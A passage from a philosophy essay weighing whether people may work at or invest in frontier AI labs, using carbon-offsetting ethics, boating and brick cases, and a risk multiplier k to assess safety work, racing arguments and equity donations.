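There is an argument for going further than Unruh. One reason to give *k* a high value is that it stops us from harming some people in order to benefit others. But extinction threatens the same 8 billion people whichever lab causes it. If a researcher adds 2 in a million to that risk and removes 5 in a million, each person's risk falls by 3 in a million, and nobody is put at greater risk to make others safer. So we should subtract the risk she removes from the risk she adds before applying *k*. Her work then passes even if *k* is 1,000, because there is no net increase in risk for *k* to multiply.

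*The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, by John, Askell and Wilkinson, gives an example that seems to refute this. Carolina, a mercenary, is shooting at a crowd of civilians. She fires several bullets almost straight up, so that they will come down on the crowd half a minute later. Then she feels guilty and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. She doesn't know who will put it on, and given what she knows, it lowers each person's risk of death by at least as much as her bullets raised it. Everyone's prospects are at least as good as before she fired those bullets, yet she clearly acts wrongly.

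But the person who gets the vest is probably not one of Carolina's victims. Some people die so that someone else can live, which is what *k* should guard against. Carbon offsets have the same problem. John and colleagues point out that emitting carbon in one place and capturing it in another changes the weather, so storms decades later strike different people. In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity respond to a similar argument from Orri Stefánsson by distinguishing between possibly changing who suffers harm and making anyone's prospects worse. The problem hardly arises with extinction, because either everyone alive at the time dies or nobody does.

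Carolina could also have thrown her vest without firing. This is a more serious problem for people at labs. If a researcher could do the same safety work without helping to build more powerful models, the risk she adds isn't needed to make people safer. Judging only the net effect would combine a harmful act with a separate good one. It therefore seems right to set *k* aside only when the same people bear both risks, each of them becomes safer, and the added risk is an unavoidable part of what makes them safer. An alignment researcher who needs access to frontier models might meet these conditions, but a pretraining researcher who volunteers for a safety project one day a week does not.

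Even if her contribution makes people safer, and so doesn't sacrifice them to others, they can still object that she made the decision for them without their consent.

### When a worse lab would build it anyway

Carlsmith's only viable justification for building superintelligence, and the capabilities employee's defence of working at Anthropic, rest on what other labs would otherwise do. Barry and Cullity are sceptical of this kind of justification. Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, sets out their cases, which concern a man who wants to go boating. His trip releases 100 units of a toxin into a river, enough to cause one expected cancer death in the town downstream:

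- He goes boating and runs an extractor that removes 100 units. This is permissible, because the town is no worse off than if he had stayed at home.
- The town has already paid him to remove 100 units, and he then goes boating. This is wrong, because he owed the town the extraction anyway and can't use it to make up for his trip.
- His neighbour Ned was about to go boating. He pays Ned to stay at home, and goes instead. The river contains no more toxin than it would have done, but Barry and Cullity think this is wrong too.

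A lab that takes money earmarked for safety research already owes that research to the funder, so it can't also count the research as compensation for building a more dangerous model.

Barry and Cullity condemn the third case by comparing the man's conduct with a situation in which neither he nor Ned goes boating. In effect, nobody gets credit for preventing someone else from imposing a risk. Berkey thinks this goes too far. Suppose the extractor costs $100 and Ned would accept the same amount not to go boating. Since the man could permissibly go boating and extract the toxin, Berkey finds it implausible that paying Ned instead makes his trip wrong. But if no extractor exists, nobody may go boating. The man would then be using Ned's wrongful plan to justify a trip that would otherwise be forbidden, and only he would benefit.

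On either view, "a worse lab would do it" is a poor excuse at present. If Carlsmith is right that nobody has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, labs have no equivalent of the extractor. A lab also has a weaker case than the man who pays off Ned, because Ned stays at home, while Anthropic's rivals have gone on training models.

Still, the boating cases leave out the best reason for wanting a more careful lab. Suppose that only one boat is for hire. Ned would release 100 units with it, and the man would release 40 because he takes more care. If the man could hire the boat and leave it moored, he should. But if someone will certainly take it out, the people downstream have reason to want it to be him. Berkey accepts that one person's wrongful plans can permit another to do something otherwise wrong, as when a bystander uses force to stop a murder, but the justification then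 comes from the victim's interests, not the bystander's. A lab could argue similarly if it raced only as far as protecting the public required. Its justification would be that racing was the lesser evil, not that it had offset its risk, so *k* would still apply.

This argument is much less useful to investors. Someone who buys new shares in Anthropic for the return may believe that it is a careful developer, but she gives it money whether or not it acts like one, and she could fund safety research elsewhere. A cloud company has a better argument if it uses its contract to insist on precautions that the lab would not otherwise take.

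### Giving away money earned at a lab

People who work at labs may also hope to justify their work by giving away their pay, in which case the benefit comes from the money rather than the work. According to one employee, Anthropic has offered some early staff a three-to-one match on donations of up to half their equity, and later staff a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. Another employee has made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity.

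John and colleagues use an example to classify attempts to make up for harm. Hiroki drops a brick over Gemma's foot. If he catches it in time, he prevents the harm. If it breaks her foot, he can compensate her by paying her hospital bills. He can also give to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, which prevents similar injuries to other people, or to UNICEF, which helps other people in different ways. They argue that on ordinary non-consequentialist views, only catching the brick can make dropping it permissible. Their clearest example is Marvin, who burns down a house with a family of six inside and then pays for fire safety in poor countries, preventing at least as many deaths.

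A lab researcher who donates to malaria charities is like Hiroki when he gives to UNICEF. Her gift doesn't make most of the people it saves from malaria any safer from AI, and it does nothing for the rest of the 8 billion. If she does harm at the lab, the donation may not count at all, and if it does, it has to pass the test with *k* at its full value.

Consequentialists usually reject such offsets for another reason: the person could have donated without doing the harm. John and colleagues note an exception for people who can get the money only by doing the harm, though they think such people are choosing a lesser evil rather than offsetting. The exception applies to much lab equity, as it does to Sophie's petrochemical salary in MacAskill's example. So in these cases a consequentialist should count the donation in full.

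Even so, a large donation may not offset the risk that the donor's work adds. Suppose an early employee gives away $2 million of equity and the match raises the total to $8 million. If saving a life costs $5,000, the gift saves 1,600 people. If her work adds 2 in a million to the risk of extinction, it adds 16,000 expected deaths, ten times as many. The donation therefore does not justify her work, even when *k* is 1. It would justify it if the added risk were less than 0.2 in a million, which may well be true of an accountant at the lab.

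Donations to outside research on AI safety match the harm better, because they can reduce the same danger to the same people. On carbon emissions, Stefánsson argues that we have stronger reasons to give to highly effective charities than to offset, mainly because offsetting doesn't reduce the risk to the people our emissions endanger. Berkey, in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, also argues that doing more good sometimes takes priority over offsetting. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) replies that we have stronger reason to offset if doing so fulfils even some of our duties to the specific people we put at risk. Stefánsson's main reason doesn't apply to AI, because everyone is at risk and safety research can help everyone. A former lab researcher with shares to give away therefore has a special reason to fund safety research, even if malaria nets would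 save more lives per dollar.

Equity also gives its owner a reason to want the lab to grow. Carlsmith recognises this conflict of interest and has provisionally decided to accept his shares, partly for what he could donate and partly for his own security, freedom and family. A colleague says the value of such shares hardly affects their own decisions, but critics answer that people are poor judges of what influences them. Since a donor at a lab must estimate both *b* and *h* herself, the prospect of making a large gift may lead her to underestimate the harm it is supposed to outweigh.

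### Whether refusing comes before helping

People usually have more than two options. 80,000 Hours lists government institutes, nonprofit research groups and universities where people can work on AI safety without helping a frontier lab. Suppose the first researcher could take such a job, where she would remove 2 in a million of risk and add none. At the lab, she would remove 5 in a million and add 2 in a million.

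If her duty not to contribute is weak, *k* is 1, and she can compare the jobs directly. The lab job reduces the risk by 3 in a million on balance and the outside job by 2, so she should join the lab. If *k* is 2, the lab job still passes the original test, because 5 is more than 4. But the added risk now counts double, so the lab job is worth only 1 in a million, less than the outside job. She may prefer the lab on safety grounds only if 5 − 2*k* is greater than 2, so *k* must be below 1.5.

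If her duty is strict, she has to rule out any job that involves doing harm before she compares how much good the others would do. A large enough benefit can still override a strict duty. Someone who would remove a risk of 5,000 in a million by joining the lab could justify adding a risk of 2 in a million, even if *k* were 1,000. But a small improvement on what she could do elsewhere wouldn't justify it. *Carbon Offsetting* (2024) similarly concludes that we should offset the emissions we cause, but that avoiding them is morally preferable.

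A strict duty not to add to the danger might also require her to give up a career and valuable shares, while a duty to aid would rarely require her to give up as much to reduce the danger. She might therefore wrong every living person by joining the lab, even if she made them all slightly safer, but she could refuse the job and become a gardener without wronging anyone. This is hard to accept if she could do the work only at the lab, but much easier if she could take the outside job, where she could help reduce the danger without adding to it.
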